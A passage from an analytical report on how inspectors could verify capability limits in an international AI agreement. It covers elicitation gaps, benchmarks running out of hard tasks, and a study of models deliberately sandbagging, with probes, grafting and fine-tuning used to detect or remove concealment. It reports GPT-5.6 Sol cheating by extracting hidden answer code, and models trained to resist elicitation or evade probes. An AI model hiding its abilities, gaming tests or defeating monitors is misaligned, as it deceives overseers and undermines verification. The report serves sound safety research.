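| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1% | 19% | 4% | 21% |

More attempts with the original prompt would not have closed the gap. Every success it produced was partial and earned half marks, so Glazunov and Brand expected those scores to level off at about 50%.

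The researchers had set out to show that others had underestimated the models, but their own scaffold had a gap too, because the prompt never mentioned that the model should exploit a flaw. When they added one sentence about it, Gemini 1.5 Flash rose from 26% to as much as 72% over 20 attempts. On a second set of tasks, Gemini 1.5 Pro rose from 60% to 76% when they doubled the number of steps.

A much newer case involves ARC-AGI-3, a set of simple games without instructions. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, scores a model by how few moves it needs compared with people. GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on it, and OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes much of this to the official harness (or scaffold). The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, and dropped the oldest part of the game's record once it grew too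 long. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth as many output tokens.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize found a similar effect in September, when it tested GPT-6 Astra on games that aren't public. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, gives a score of 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With a harness that uses OpenAI's own features for keeping and condensing reasoning, the score was 99.9%. The higher score also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, so a tighter budget would not have kept a rival from getting it. At low reasoning effort, the model scored 17.5% with the standard harness and 98% with the other.

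ARC Prize stands by both harnesses, because the standard one lets it compare models from different companies on equal terms. An inspector who has to estimate the most a model can do needs the score from the other harness, and can get it only by using features that the developer designed.

### Evidence from many scaffolds

Large differences also appear on practical tasks. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (Riegler, Schwall and colleagues, 2026) cites AgentFlow, a project in which software automatically proposes changes to a scaffold. With the model held fixed, success on 89 command-line tasks ranged from 20% to 80% across publicly ranked harnesses. AgentFlow's automated search, using an open-weight model, also found ten previously unknown flaws in a production web browser, all confirmed by the vendor. AgentFlow used 192 graphics chips for a week, or about 32,000 chip-hours. At $2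 an hour, that is roughly $65,000, which would be cheap for a state or an inspector. Automated search may be the most practical way for a small testing team to look through more of $H_B$.

A scaffold can succeed with little help from the model. Riegler and colleagues built a pipeline around a very small model and tested it on a program with nine planted flaws. The pipeline found all nine, but without the hand-made components the model found none that it could trigger. Fixed search patterns and prepared inputs accounted for most of the successes. An inspector should therefore run the scaffold with a much weaker model as a control. If the score hardly changes, the ability comes mostly from the scaffold, and limiting the model won't take it away from the rival.

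Gundlach, Brown and colleagues made the broadest comparison, using a public leaderboard that runs 18 models under different scaffolds on tests of programming, web browsing and scientific work. After they controlled for cost and benchmark, the choice of scaffold explained more of the variation in scores than the choice of model did. In the strongest cases, a different scaffold gave the same accuracy at a hundredth of the price, a saving they compare to about two years of falling AI prices.

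On one benchmark, switching to a specialist scaffold raised some models' scores and lowered others', so a tester can't assume that the best scaffold for one model suits another. The study is a rough first estimate because it measures everything against one general-purpose scaffold, some of the specialist scaffolds may be tuned to their benchmarks, and the researchers had Claude Opus carry out and review the data analysis.

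Small shortfalls can also compound. *Frontier Lag* gives an illustration with nine aspects of a test, such as reasoning settings, tools and scaffold. If each one delivers 95% of what it could and the effects multiply, the tester sees 63% of the model's ability. At 90% each, the figure is 39%. The loss could be smaller because the aspects interact, and a good choice on one can make up for a poor choice on another. Readers often can't tell how well a test was set up. Only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

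### Larger budgets and more attempts

The evidence on token budgets is mixed. In the UK AISI's hacking simulations, Claude Mythos Preview's performance was still improving at 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the cap that AISI uses for its estimates of task length.

METR found that extra tokens had almost no effect in its tests on software tasks. It measures software ability by "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of a skilled person's work, that a model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) reports that quadrupling Claude Opus 4.5's tokens per task, from 8 million to 32 million, barely changed the preliminary result. The difference may come from the tasks. A long attack on a network offers many paths, and extra tokens let a model try more of them, but a model that misunderstands a programming task can use any number of tokens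 on the wrong plan. An inspector would therefore have to look, for each kind of task, for the point where extra tokens stop helping.

Extra attempts also help unevenly. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR runs each task six times. Unlimited attempts would therefore raise GPT-5's score on these tasks to about two-thirds, plus any tasks it failed all six times but could eventually solve. GPT-4 Turbo, by contrast, went from 71% to 100% with ten attempts.

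### Tests that run out of hard tasks

A test can also miss ability when its tasks are too easy for the model. To estimate a time horizon, METR fits a curve to a model's success on tasks of different lengths and finds the length at which the success rate falls to 50%. If the model succeeds at nearly everything, few tasks are left to show where its success rate starts to fall.

In December 2025, METR didn't have enough long tasks to set a confident upper bound on the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5. *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, a forum post that relays METR's announcement, gives a 95% interval from under two hours to more than 20. METR doubted that the top of the interval reflected the model's real ability. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the task suite to 228 tasks and raised the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31.

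The larger suite was enough for only a few months. METR evaluated an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its time horizon at "at least 16 hours". The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* gives the 95% interval as 8.5 to 55 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Another forum post, *Over eight months of progress in two*, converted the model's jump on Epoch's index into time horizon and got about 87 hours. That estimate is speculative because it assumes the two measures rise together, but METR's tasks could not reliably measure horizons in that range.

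Longer tasks won't be easy to add. A commenter on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that few people can complete very long tasks, so there are fewer and fewer human times to compare the models with. Other tests are reaching their limits too. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on very hard mathematics problems and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test, and says both scores are at the limit of what the tests can measure.

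A test that runs out of hard tasks can still prove that a model breaches a limit within the test's range, but it can't prove compliance with a higher limit. Suppose an agreement banned models that succeed half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours. The interval for Mythos Preview includes 40 hours, so METR's test would not have shown whether the model complied.

### Eleven hours or more than 270

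In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, and the result depended mostly on how METR scored the answers. The model often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR (2026) gives three readings of the same runs.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
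|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the run | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. The estimate is so imprecise because discarding the runs left no data for several of the longest tasks. Technical choices about the curve matter little by comparison. For example, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) estimates that capping task length at eight hours lowers the 50% horizon by 10–15%.

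None of the three figures is an upper limit, and METR doesn't regard any of them as a robust measurement. When a model cheats on a task, testers don't learn whether it could have done the work honestly. The standard method assumes that it couldn't, which lowers the estimate. How testers should score cheating also depends on what an agreement limits. Stealing the answer shouldn't count as success if the agreement limits software engineering ability, but if it limits hacking, getting at hidden source code may be the ability in question.

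METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. A foreign evaluator might not get such scores, or might have no reason to trust them.

### Whether stronger models need less help

The gap would be easier to manage if it shrank as models improved. Barnett and Thiergart thought in 2024 that future models might rely less on scaffolds and special tools, though they called this "a very uncertain prediction".

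METR found little sign that its general-purpose scaffolds understate what models can do. Critics had suspected that they did, and *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* made that complaint before it was corrected to say that METR had checked. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool, and GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's equivalent. When METR randomly resampled the results many times, Claude Code beat METR's simple loop in 50.7% of the resamples, or about half the time, and Codex beat METR's more elaborate scaffold in only 14.5%. The check covered two models, and METR admitted that its versions of the two tools were still rough. A version of GPT-5 trained for Codex might also have done better, though METR doubted that it would more than double the time horizon.

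In one ARC-AGI-3 experiment, ARC Prize gave GPT-6 Astra only a place to run code, and the model wrote its own tools for each game, including a program for solving mazes and another for predicting how guards would move. This also gives some support to the idea that a model that can build its own tools depends less on testers to think of the right ones, as long as they let it run code.

But the other evidence suggests that scaffolds remain important as models improve. In the Naptime tests, the weaker models gained little in one attempt because they couldn't handle so many tools at once, while the stronger ones gained a great deal. Astra, one of the strongest models of 2026, still lost more than a third of its score when the harness didn't preserve its reasoning. Gundlach and colleagues expect scaffolds to stay important or become more so, partly because a company can train a model inside its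 own scaffold and outsiders would struggle to match the combination, but they had no data over time to test this.

Much of the disagreement arises because METR and ARC Prize made different comparisons. METR compared competent scaffolds, after adjusting its setup on separate practice tasks, while ARC Prize compared a harness that preserved the model's memory with one that didn't. The gap between two good setups for a current model looks modest, at least on software tasks, but one missing feature can lower a score by tens of points. With the right harness, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every reasoning setting, although the test's 100% maximum limits how much variation it can show.

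This is fairly good news for a government testing its own companies' models, because the developers can tell it which settings matter. It helps a foreign evaluator less, since they may not know that a feature is missing.

### Setting a margin from past gaps

In its Preparedness Framework, the policy it uses to judge how dangerous its models are, OpenAI treats any one-time elicitation as a lower bound on capability. Riegler and colleagues say the same of every provider's evaluation. A company that runs its model on its own servers can tolerate this uncertainty because it can add safeguards when someone finds a better elicitation method, but inspectors can't add safeguards to a rival's model they have certified.

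They could try to build the margin from past cases. Percentage points are awkward for this because scores can't pass 100%, so it helps to work with odds. If $s$ is the tester's score, $U$ is the ceiling, and $g$ is the factor by which better elicitation might multiply the odds of success, then

$$\frac{U}{1-U}=g\cdot\frac{s}{1-s}$$

For a limit of 50%, the tester can clear a model only if it scores $1/(1+g)$ or less.

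| Past case | Change in score | $g$ | Highest score that clears a 50% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol on public ARC-AGI-3 games | 13.3% to 38.3% | 4 | 20% |
| One model on 89 command-line tasks, worst harness to best | 20% to 80% | 16 | 6% |
| GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, maximum reasoning in both harnesses | 62.7% to 98.6% | 42 | 2.3% |
| GPT-4 Turbo on buffer overflows, one attempt | 5% to 71% | 47 | 2.1% |

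The ARC-AGI-3 rows are approximate because those scores measure efficiency, not success rates. With a margin based on the last row, a model that scored 20% would have an upper limit of 92%. Only very weak models could pass, so developers would have little reason to sign an agreement that treated nearly every useful model as suspect.

The table is also biased towards large gaps, because those are the ones people write about. METR's comparison suggests a $g$ of about 1 for skilled testers, but nobody knows how often a skilled team has missed something as large as the gaps in the table.

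Retesting old models would show how much testers miss. Testers would record a model's best score and the budget they spent, and keep the weights unchanged. One, two and five years later, another team would spend the same budget using the best methods of the day and publish the gain, even if it was zero. If 19 models had been retested this way, and the next model was no different in kind, its gain would have only a 1 in 20 chance of exceeding the largest of the 19. That largest gain would then serve as a 95% margin for what testers had missed in the next model.

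The weak point is the assumption that the next model is no different in kind, since a new training method could change how models respond to elicitation. The second team might also miss something, so each gain would itself be a lower bound. The tasks also need to be hard enough for a better model to score higher. The buffer overflow tasks can't show further gains because GPT-4 Turbo has already scored 100% on them, but it reached only 55% in 20 attempts on Naptime's other set of tasks after Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut.

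*Frontier Lag* leaves rerunning old evaluations to future work. Open-weight models are the natural place to start, because nobody can withdraw or alter the copies that testers already hold. OpenAI's gpt-oss is an especially good candidate because its developers described how they tried to make it dangerous in 2025 and what budget they assumed. The margin would also have to match the inspection schedule. It would need to cover the one-year gain under an agreement with annual inspections, and every method invented afterwards for a model whose weights are public.

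## Whether a hidden capability survives training and inspection

The shortfalls in the last section arose because testers missed something, and a better team could have avoided them. A rival who wants to stay under a capability limit may instead submit a model built to underperform on tests. More trials of the same kind don't help against that, and in the earlier example they raised the estimated probability of a hidden ability from 5% to about 9%. Fine-tuning the model or inspecting its weights might lower that probability, and several groups have tested these methods on models whose hidden abilities they already knew.

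### Five models, two of them holding back

The most realistic test is a game that UK AISI ran with FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI safety, and Samuel Marks of Anthropic. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how a red team prepared five models and chose five kinds of task: reasoning puzzles, programming, hard science questions, hacking puzzles and tic-tac-toe. Two of the models, Cedar and Oak, performed below their ability unless the prompt contained a secret password, which let the organisers prove that the ability was there. The other three were honest, though two had harmless habits that might look suspicious, such as overusing double negatives or switching languages while reasoning.

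A blue team then had to work out which models were concealing ability. In the first phase, it had the models' weights and 160 person-hours. It could read transcripts, try prompts and measure the models' internal activity, but it could not train them. In the second phase, it had another 80 person-hours and could train each model on up to 16 worked solutions per task. A classification counted as correct if the team was at least 90% confident that a concealing model was concealing, or at most 50% confident that an honest model was.

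| Model | What it was | Blue team's confidence that it was concealing, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | concealing on most tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | concealing on hacking puzzles only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | honest | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | honest | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | honest | 95% | 95% |

Before training, the team was right about one of the five models. It accused all three honest models and wrote that Cedar was the only one anyone should deploy. Training exposed Cedar and cleared Maple, but it also led the team to drop its correct suspicion of Oak, leaving it right about two of the five. Tossing a coin would get 2.5 right on average. Taylor and colleagues think the table probably overstates the team's confidence because of the 90% rule.

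Prompting misled the team most. They tried 16 instructions, including Bible verses and requests to do badly, expecting that only a concealing model would improve with a prompt that shouldn't help. Honest models often improved just as much, and some improved more than Cedar. Cedar's errors also looked like a weaker model's ordinary mistakes, and according to Mahran's theory, behaviour alone can't expose a model in that case. An automated transcript reader found Baobab's score of 49.9% suspicious because it was so close to half.

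Yew is the most worrying case for an inspector. It was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, the team's small, honest comparison model, with extra layers that did nothing. The team expected a model of its apparent size to perform better and wrongly concluded that it was hiding something. A foreign laboratory could face the same accusation if its expensive model turned out badly.

The blue team had done much better in a 40-hour trial game, in which the red team made only a token effort. The blue team caught one of the two models that were hiding a capability, moderately suspected the other and accused no honest models. A state laboratory that wanted to evade a limit would presumably try harder than the red team did.

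### What one worked solution recovered

For the second phase, the blue team took a single correct solution written by a stronger model, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and kept the version that improved most. Cedar's scores rose sharply on the tasks where the team tried this, surpassing the level that the password unlocked. The team ran out of time before trying it on hacking puzzles, the only task on which Oak was holding back. When the researchers ran that test after the game, Oak's score rose by about 35 percentage points.

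One demonstration of the right task therefore restored full performance in both concealing models. This is the most encouraging result for inspectors, but it comes from only two models, both based on Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers recovered Oak's ability only when they already knew where to look. By the earlier calculation, which required 59 successes out of 59 to show 95% reliability, two out of two shows only that the method works on at least 22% of such models. Even that assumes a rival's concealing models would resemble these two.

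The method also raised the scores of honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on the science questions, and the small comparison model gained 10 on reasoning puzzles. Most models became nearly perfect at tic-tac-toe, but only because the opponent always replied the same way, so a model could win by copying the moves in the demonstration. The rules of the exercise counted a model as concealing if the password raised its score by 10 points or more, so training could raise an honest model's score by as much as a concealing model had been hiding.

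The size of the gain was also a poor measure of how much Oak was hiding. Oak gained about 35 points from training on hacking puzzles but only 13 from its password. The other 22 or so came from ordinary improvement and perhaps luck, since keeping the best of several versions favours lucky scores.

The choice of demonstration task mattered a great deal. Cedar, which held back broadly, improved on most tasks after training on almost any one of them. Training on a single science solution raised its hacking score by 17 points. Oak didn't improve on hacking puzzles after training on other tasks, so the team cleared it. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests recovered no hidden capability from either, and scores generally fell. Removing refusals had accounted for much of the biology gain in OpenAI's gpt-oss test, but an inspector who stopped at that step could miss a model like Oak.

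To bring out a hidden capability through training, an inspector needs a correct example of the dangerous task itself, which may be secret or unsafe to produce. A model that hides only some of its abilities can improve when trained on a harmless substitute and still fail at the dangerous task.

### Removing concealment and detecting it

The blue team was trying to detect concealment, so it had to identify the models that were holding back without accusing honest developers. Removing concealment is easier, because the tester trains every model on the task and records how well it does afterwards, without needing to know why it improved. Baobab's 10-point gain was a false alarm for detection, but it is not a problem for removal, because $C_B$ already includes any ability that modest training can bring out.

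An agreement to limit AI capabilities mainly needs a way to remove sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on tests. Taylor and colleagues also recommend that developers prioritize removal, by training the model on the task being tested, until better detection exists.

How much removal reduces the suspicion of a hidden ability depends on how often it works. Let $q$ be the chance that training brings out an ability that a model is hiding. In the earlier example, the odds after a long run of failures were 50 to 5 that the ability was absent and not hidden. If training then fails to raise the score as well, the probability that the ability is still there is

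$$\frac{5(1-q)}{50+5(1-q)}$$

If training works nine times in ten, the suspicion of a hidden capability falls from 9% to 1%. If it works only 22% of the time, the highest rate that two successes in two attempts can guarantee, the suspicion falls to 7%. The training-based case for a ceiling depends largely on which success rate is closer to the truth for the rival's models.

An agreement would still need detection for some purposes. The parties might ban deliberate concealment itself, as arms treaties have banned interference with the other side's monitoring, and a government would want evidence before making that accusation in public. An inspector can also use detection to look for signs that removal has failed. If a model's score stays flat after training but its internal activity suggests it is holding back, the inspector has a reason to try another method. Judging by the auditing game,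 though, a treaty that treated a detector's verdict as proof of cheating would produce many false accusations.

### What an inspector can find in the weights

Someone who holds the weights can watch the numbers that pass between the model's layers while it answers, called activations. The method that takes the fewest resources is a probe, a simple classifier that turns activations into a score. The blue team trained its probes on statements that a model made while pretending to be an honest or a dishonest character, then ran them during the tests.

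The probes were arguably the best evidence the team had before training. They gave Cedar high scores for deception across many tasks, and no other model's scores were so consistently high. The team gave this little weight because it couldn't be sure what the probes were detecting. It had some reason for caution. Baobab's double negatives set off the probes, and the team couldn't cleanly subtract that effect. Maple looked deceptive until the researchers, after the game, compared it with a wider sample of ordinary conversations. The probes failed on Oak, scoring it no higher when it was concealing than when its password was present.

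The rules also barred the red team from training its models to defeat probes, which test a model's internal activity. Taylor and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers trained models to evade such tests. A rival developer would not be bound by this rule, so the results probably overstate how well probes would work on its models.

After the game, the researchers tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into thousands of features that software labels in plain words. Some of the features most active in Cedar and Oak had labels about errors, hedging or refusal. But in the original, honest Llama model, the strongest feature during the same tests was about refusing unethical requests, which an inspector could easily have mistaken for evidence of a hidden capability. Taylor and colleagues were divided on whether the method would have helped.

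Another technique adds small random changes to the weights, on the theory that concealment is more fragile than the concealed ability. The tester tries several amounts of noise and keeps the best score. The best noisy version beat the original by about 9% on average where Cedar and Oak were holding back, and by about 4% on tasks where they were performing well. The difference is real but too small and inconsistent to prove that a model is holding back. In models that researchers had merely told to do badly, noise roughly doubled the score, so early successes with such models made the technique look better than it is.

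Grafting has the most impressive numbers. Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, record a model's activations when it behaves honestly and when it holds back, and find the direction $v$ in which the two averages differ. While the model is holding back, they then overwrite its position along that direction with the honest value $t^*$:

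$$h \;\mapsto\; h + (t^* - h\cdot v)\,v$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, and the rest of $h$ stays as it was. In one small model, the position was −28 when the model held back and +68 when it was honest. As the researchers moved the position from one value towards the other, accuracy stayed low until about 60% of the way and then jumped, so the concealment worked like a switch. This helps explain why steering a model's activations failed in *The Elicitation Game*. Steering may not move the position past the threshold, whereas grafting sets it to a value known to be on the other side.

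On eleven models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion weights, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the difference between the concealed and honest scores. Fine-tuning recovered 90% to 103%, and random noise recovered at most 3%. Two to five pairs of examples were enough to find the direction.

The difficulty for an inspector is getting an honest reference. Le and colleagues mostly got theirs by giving the model its password, but an inspector who had the password could use it to unlock the hidden ability directly. Their results show that the reference need not come from the dangerous task. A handful of honest answers to school science questions, obtained with the password, recovered about 90% of a hidden score on hazardous biology. Without any password, the recovery was only about 28%, and a reference taken from a model that concealed its ability in a different way recovered roughly nothing.

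Grafting also failed on a model that the researchers had deliberately hardened against elicitation, and fine-tuning recovered at most 19% of the missing performance. The model still had the ability, since the password restored its performance almost completely. On a similar hardened model from *The Elicitation Game*, grafting appeared to recover 89% when the researchers looked only at which answer letter the model favoured, but only 35% when they required coherent text. An inspector who relied on multiple-choice scores would have wrongly concluded that grafting had recovered most of the missing performance.

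*A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) is a follow-up by the same three researchers, so it isn't an independent check. It argues that a graft has to come after the model has detected that it should hold back and before it settles on an answer. A graft at a single well-chosen layer worked in 28 of 33 runs and typically recovered 96% of the difference on new questions. Grafting failed at every layer of the hardened models, but a second method, which replays the activations that the password leaves behind, worked on them. The exact content of the password mattered surprisingly little, so an inspector might be able to use a substitute, but the method still starts from a model that has a password.

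None of these tools can guarantee that an inspector will find behaviour a developer has carefully planted. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that finding planted behaviour can be computationally infeasible, and that for some kinds of model this holds even if the inspector has the weights.

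### When fine-tuning recovers little

The evidence for fine-tuning looked fairly consistent until November 2026. In *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) tried several elicitation methods on small Mistral models from *The Elicitation Game*. Two of the models had abilities locked behind a password, and two were hardened versions. The table gives the percentage of questions each model answered correctly after each method, averaged over five runs for the methods that change the weights.

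| Method | Password, base model | Password, chat model | Hardened, base model | Hardened, chat model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five worked examples in the prompt | 58% | 51% | 27% | 28% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer | 57% | 50% | 61% | 25% |
| Random noise in the weights | 16% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| Fine-tuning all the weights | 28% | 18% | 58% | 29% |
| Fine-tuning a small add-on | 39% | 21% | 55% | 34% |
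| Adjusting selected parts of the network | 52% | 52% | 57% | 39% |

On the two password models, ordinary fine-tuning did worse than putting five examples in the prompt. The last row is the researchers' own method, which looks for attention heads (the parts of a model that pass information between words) that work together less when the model holds back, and trains only those heads. It did best or nearly best among the methods that change weights. But simple prompting beat it on one password model, and writing the start of the answer for the model beat it on one hardened model.

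These seem to be the same password models from which Le and colleagues recovered 94% and 99% of the concealed performance by grafting. The two results aren't in direct conflict, because Le and colleagues used the password to get their honest reference and Niyigaba and colleagues worked without it. An inspector would also lack the password.

The training examples probably explain the low figures for fine-tuning. Niyigaba and colleagues took all of theirs from a set of 400 general-knowledge questions, while the models were built to hide hazardous knowledge. This seems much like Oak's case, where training on other tasks did nothing and one example of the right task was enough. If so, the November results show how badly fine-tuning can do when the inspector lacks examples of the relevant task, as a foreign evaluator normally does, and they don't overturn the auditing game's findings.

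Results also vary by chance more than a single published score suggests. When Niyigaba and colleagues told Qwen3-32B, a larger model, to do badly and then fully fine-tuned it, its accuracy on school science questions averaged 77%, with a standard deviation of 32 points across five runs. An inspector who ran the procedure once could have gotten a very low score and reported that the model knew little. It would be safer to repeat the training several times and score the best version on questions not used to choose it.

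Inspectors may also lack experts as good as the model. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* (2026) tested whether a weaker supervisor can still draw out the best work of a model that hides its ability in mathematics, science and competitive programming. Training on demonstrations followed by reinforcement learning did so reliably, but neither method was reliable alone. According to a summary from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, reinforcement learning alone almost always taught the models to exploit flaws in the scoring, and demonstrations alone fell short when the supervisor was much weaker than the model. The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models* notes that the tasks were short and single-step, so the results reveal little about long hacking or research projects.

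The study also warns that a model which can tell training from real use may do its best during training and hold back again later. This is a serious problem for a developer who wants the model to keep working well, but less so for an inspector, who needs to see the ability only once. If the model performs well on fresh questions during training, while it is cooperating, the inspector has seen what it can do.

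A model that keeps failing throughout the training is worse for an inspector. Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) found in *Exploration Hacking* that some models trained to resist elicitation by reinforcement learning succeeded, although training on correct demonstrations still recovered their abilities.

### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers built all the concealing models in these studies with a definite rule for when to hold back, and nearly all the models had a cue that switched the behaviour off. Taylor and colleagues think such models may be easier to unlock than one that conceals because of its own goals or works out for itself when to underperform. But a model that has to reason about whether to hold back could instead be easier to detect, because it may leave traces of that reasoning for an inspector to read, which Cedar and Oak did not.

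A better test would be another blind game, with models closer in size to the leading ones and concealment that isn't tied to a simple cue. Without a password to demonstrate the ability, the organisers would need other proof that it exists, such as a sealed record of what the model did before it began to conceal, or its score when it has no reason to hold back. They should also bring out the honest models' full abilities beforehand, because failing to do so may have caused some of the false alarms in the first game.

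The rules would have to be closer to those of a contest between states. The red team should be free to prepare its models against probes and training, with a budget like a national laboratory's. Several blue teams should work separately, because one team's poor result could come from its method or from how well it happened to work that week. Some tasks should be long and open-ended, the kind for which nobody can write a perfect demonstration.

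Most of the work comes from the number of models needed. Showing that removal is 95% reliable would again take 59 concealing models. If as many honest models were mixed in, a single blue team spending the 48 person-hours per model allowed in the first game would need about 5,700 hours, or roughly three years of one person's time. Larger models and longer tasks would add to that, but it is a small amount of work for two governments considering a treaty that depends on the answer.

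## Whether the tested model is the one that matters

Suppose that testers solved every problem so far, and both governments accepted a ceiling of 40% on a model the rival submitted. A capability-limit agreement covers every model the rival has, so the claim to verify is

$$\max_{M\in\mathcal{M}} C_B(M,T)\;\leq\; L$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of all the rival's models. A ceiling on one model doesn't limit the others. Inspectors also need to know whether the service they tested runs the model its developer claims, whether the developer will train that model further, and whether a stronger one exists in private.

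### Checking which model answers

An inspector with query access sees only text, and a developer could send the inspector's requests to a weaker model. Commercial services also change what they run for innocent reasons, such as rounding a model's weights to save money. The security company A Security had a milder problem when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Earlier runs through one provider had "heavy fallback" (switching requests to a backup), so the testers restricted their requests to a different route, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*.

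Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treated the question as a statistical comparison of two samples. The tester sends the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, then measures how similar the answers are:

$$\text{MMD}^2 = E[k(x,x')]+E[k(y,y')]-2\,E[k(x,y)]$$

Here $x$ and $x'$ are answers from the service, $y$ and $y'$ are answers from the reference, and $k$ measures how closely two answers match, for example by counting the positions at which they agree. If the two models are the same, answers from different groups match as closely on average as answers from the same group, and the result is zero.

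Suppose the reference answers "yes" to a question 60% of the time and the service 50% of the time. Two reference answers match 52% of the time, two service answers 50%, and one of each 50%, so the statistic is 0.52 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.02. Small samples also differ by chance, so the tester needs to estimate how large the statistic would usually be if both samples came from the reference. With this one prompt, detecting the difference 80% of the time would take about 390 answers from each side. Using many prompts reduces the number needed for each. Across the alterations Gao and colleagues tried, their test had a median detection rate of 77% with an average of ten samples per prompt. When they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, the answers from 11 differed from those of Meta's published weights.

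Later researchers disagree about how much such tests can detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that comparing text takes many queries and misses subtle substitutions, and that small differences in how servers compute make comparisons of log-probabilities unreliable. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that averages the log-probabilities of a single output token over repeated requests. It could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The results probably differ partly because Chauvin and colleagues compared a service with its own past, which is easier than comparing it with a copy on someone else's machines.

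The published files of an open-weight model give a foreign inspector a trustworthy reference, but nobody outside the company has a copy of a closed model. For a closed model, the inspector can often only save answers from the day of the inspection and check that the public service still matches them. This check will not detect a developer that supplied a weaker model that day and keeps it on the public service, because the answers will still match.

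A match is also a null result, since it means only that the test found no difference between the models. A model that holds back unless it sees a password, as Cedar and Oak do in the auditing game, could answer every prompt without the password just as an honest, weaker model would.

### When a ceiling expires

Even a correctly identified model can change. A ceiling for a budget $B$ already allows for some further training, because fine-tuning is one of the methods in $H_B$. Suppose the developer spends $x$ on more training and turns the tested model $M$ into $M'$. Any method that starts from $M'$ and costs $B-x$ is also a method that starts from $M$ and costs $B$, with the developer's training as its first step. So

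$$C_{B-x}(M',T)\;\leq\;C_B(M,T)\;\leq\;U$$

After further training, the old ceiling $U$ still holds, but for a smaller budget. If an agreement concerns users who can spend $1 million, inspectors could test at $1.5 million. Their ceiling would then cover a $1 million user until the developer had spent $500,000 on further training. But models score higher with a larger budget, so fewer would pass.

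New tools raise a model's capability even if nobody touches the weights. If better methods multiply the odds of success by $r$ each year, a ceiling $U$ reaches the limit $L$ after

$$t=\frac{1}{\ln r}\,\ln\!\left(\frac{L/(1-L)}{U/(1-U)}\right)\ \text{years}$$

With a ceiling of 30% and a limit of 50%, that is about seven months if $r$ is 4 and less than four months if $r$ is 16. Nobody has measured $r$ properly, but retesting old models, as described earlier, would provide a measurement.

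A workable rule would require a new test when the developer has used up the training allowance or when this time runs out, whichever comes first. Inspectors would also retest early if someone published a method that beat the margin. The time limit is easy to enforce, but the training limit depends on the developer's honesty, because a $500,000 run is far too small to be detected by the data-centre monitoring that Baker and colleagues propose. A digital fingerprint of the weights would reveal any change, but only on machines where inspectors can check it.

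Open-weight models have to be tested before release. AISI points out that once developers publish a model's weights, they can never withdraw it or control who uses it. If a retest then found a breach, testers could warn defenders, but no one could do anything about the model itself.

### Models that stay private

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published a summary of its assessment on 17 July. *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (Axios, 2026) reports that four weeks later, Z.ai announced that its successor, GLM-5.3, was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Z.ai was presumably well into developing GLM-5.3 while governments were still writing about GLM-5.2. The two-week delay was sensible, but it was half the 20 business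 days that the EU code calls for in most evaluations.

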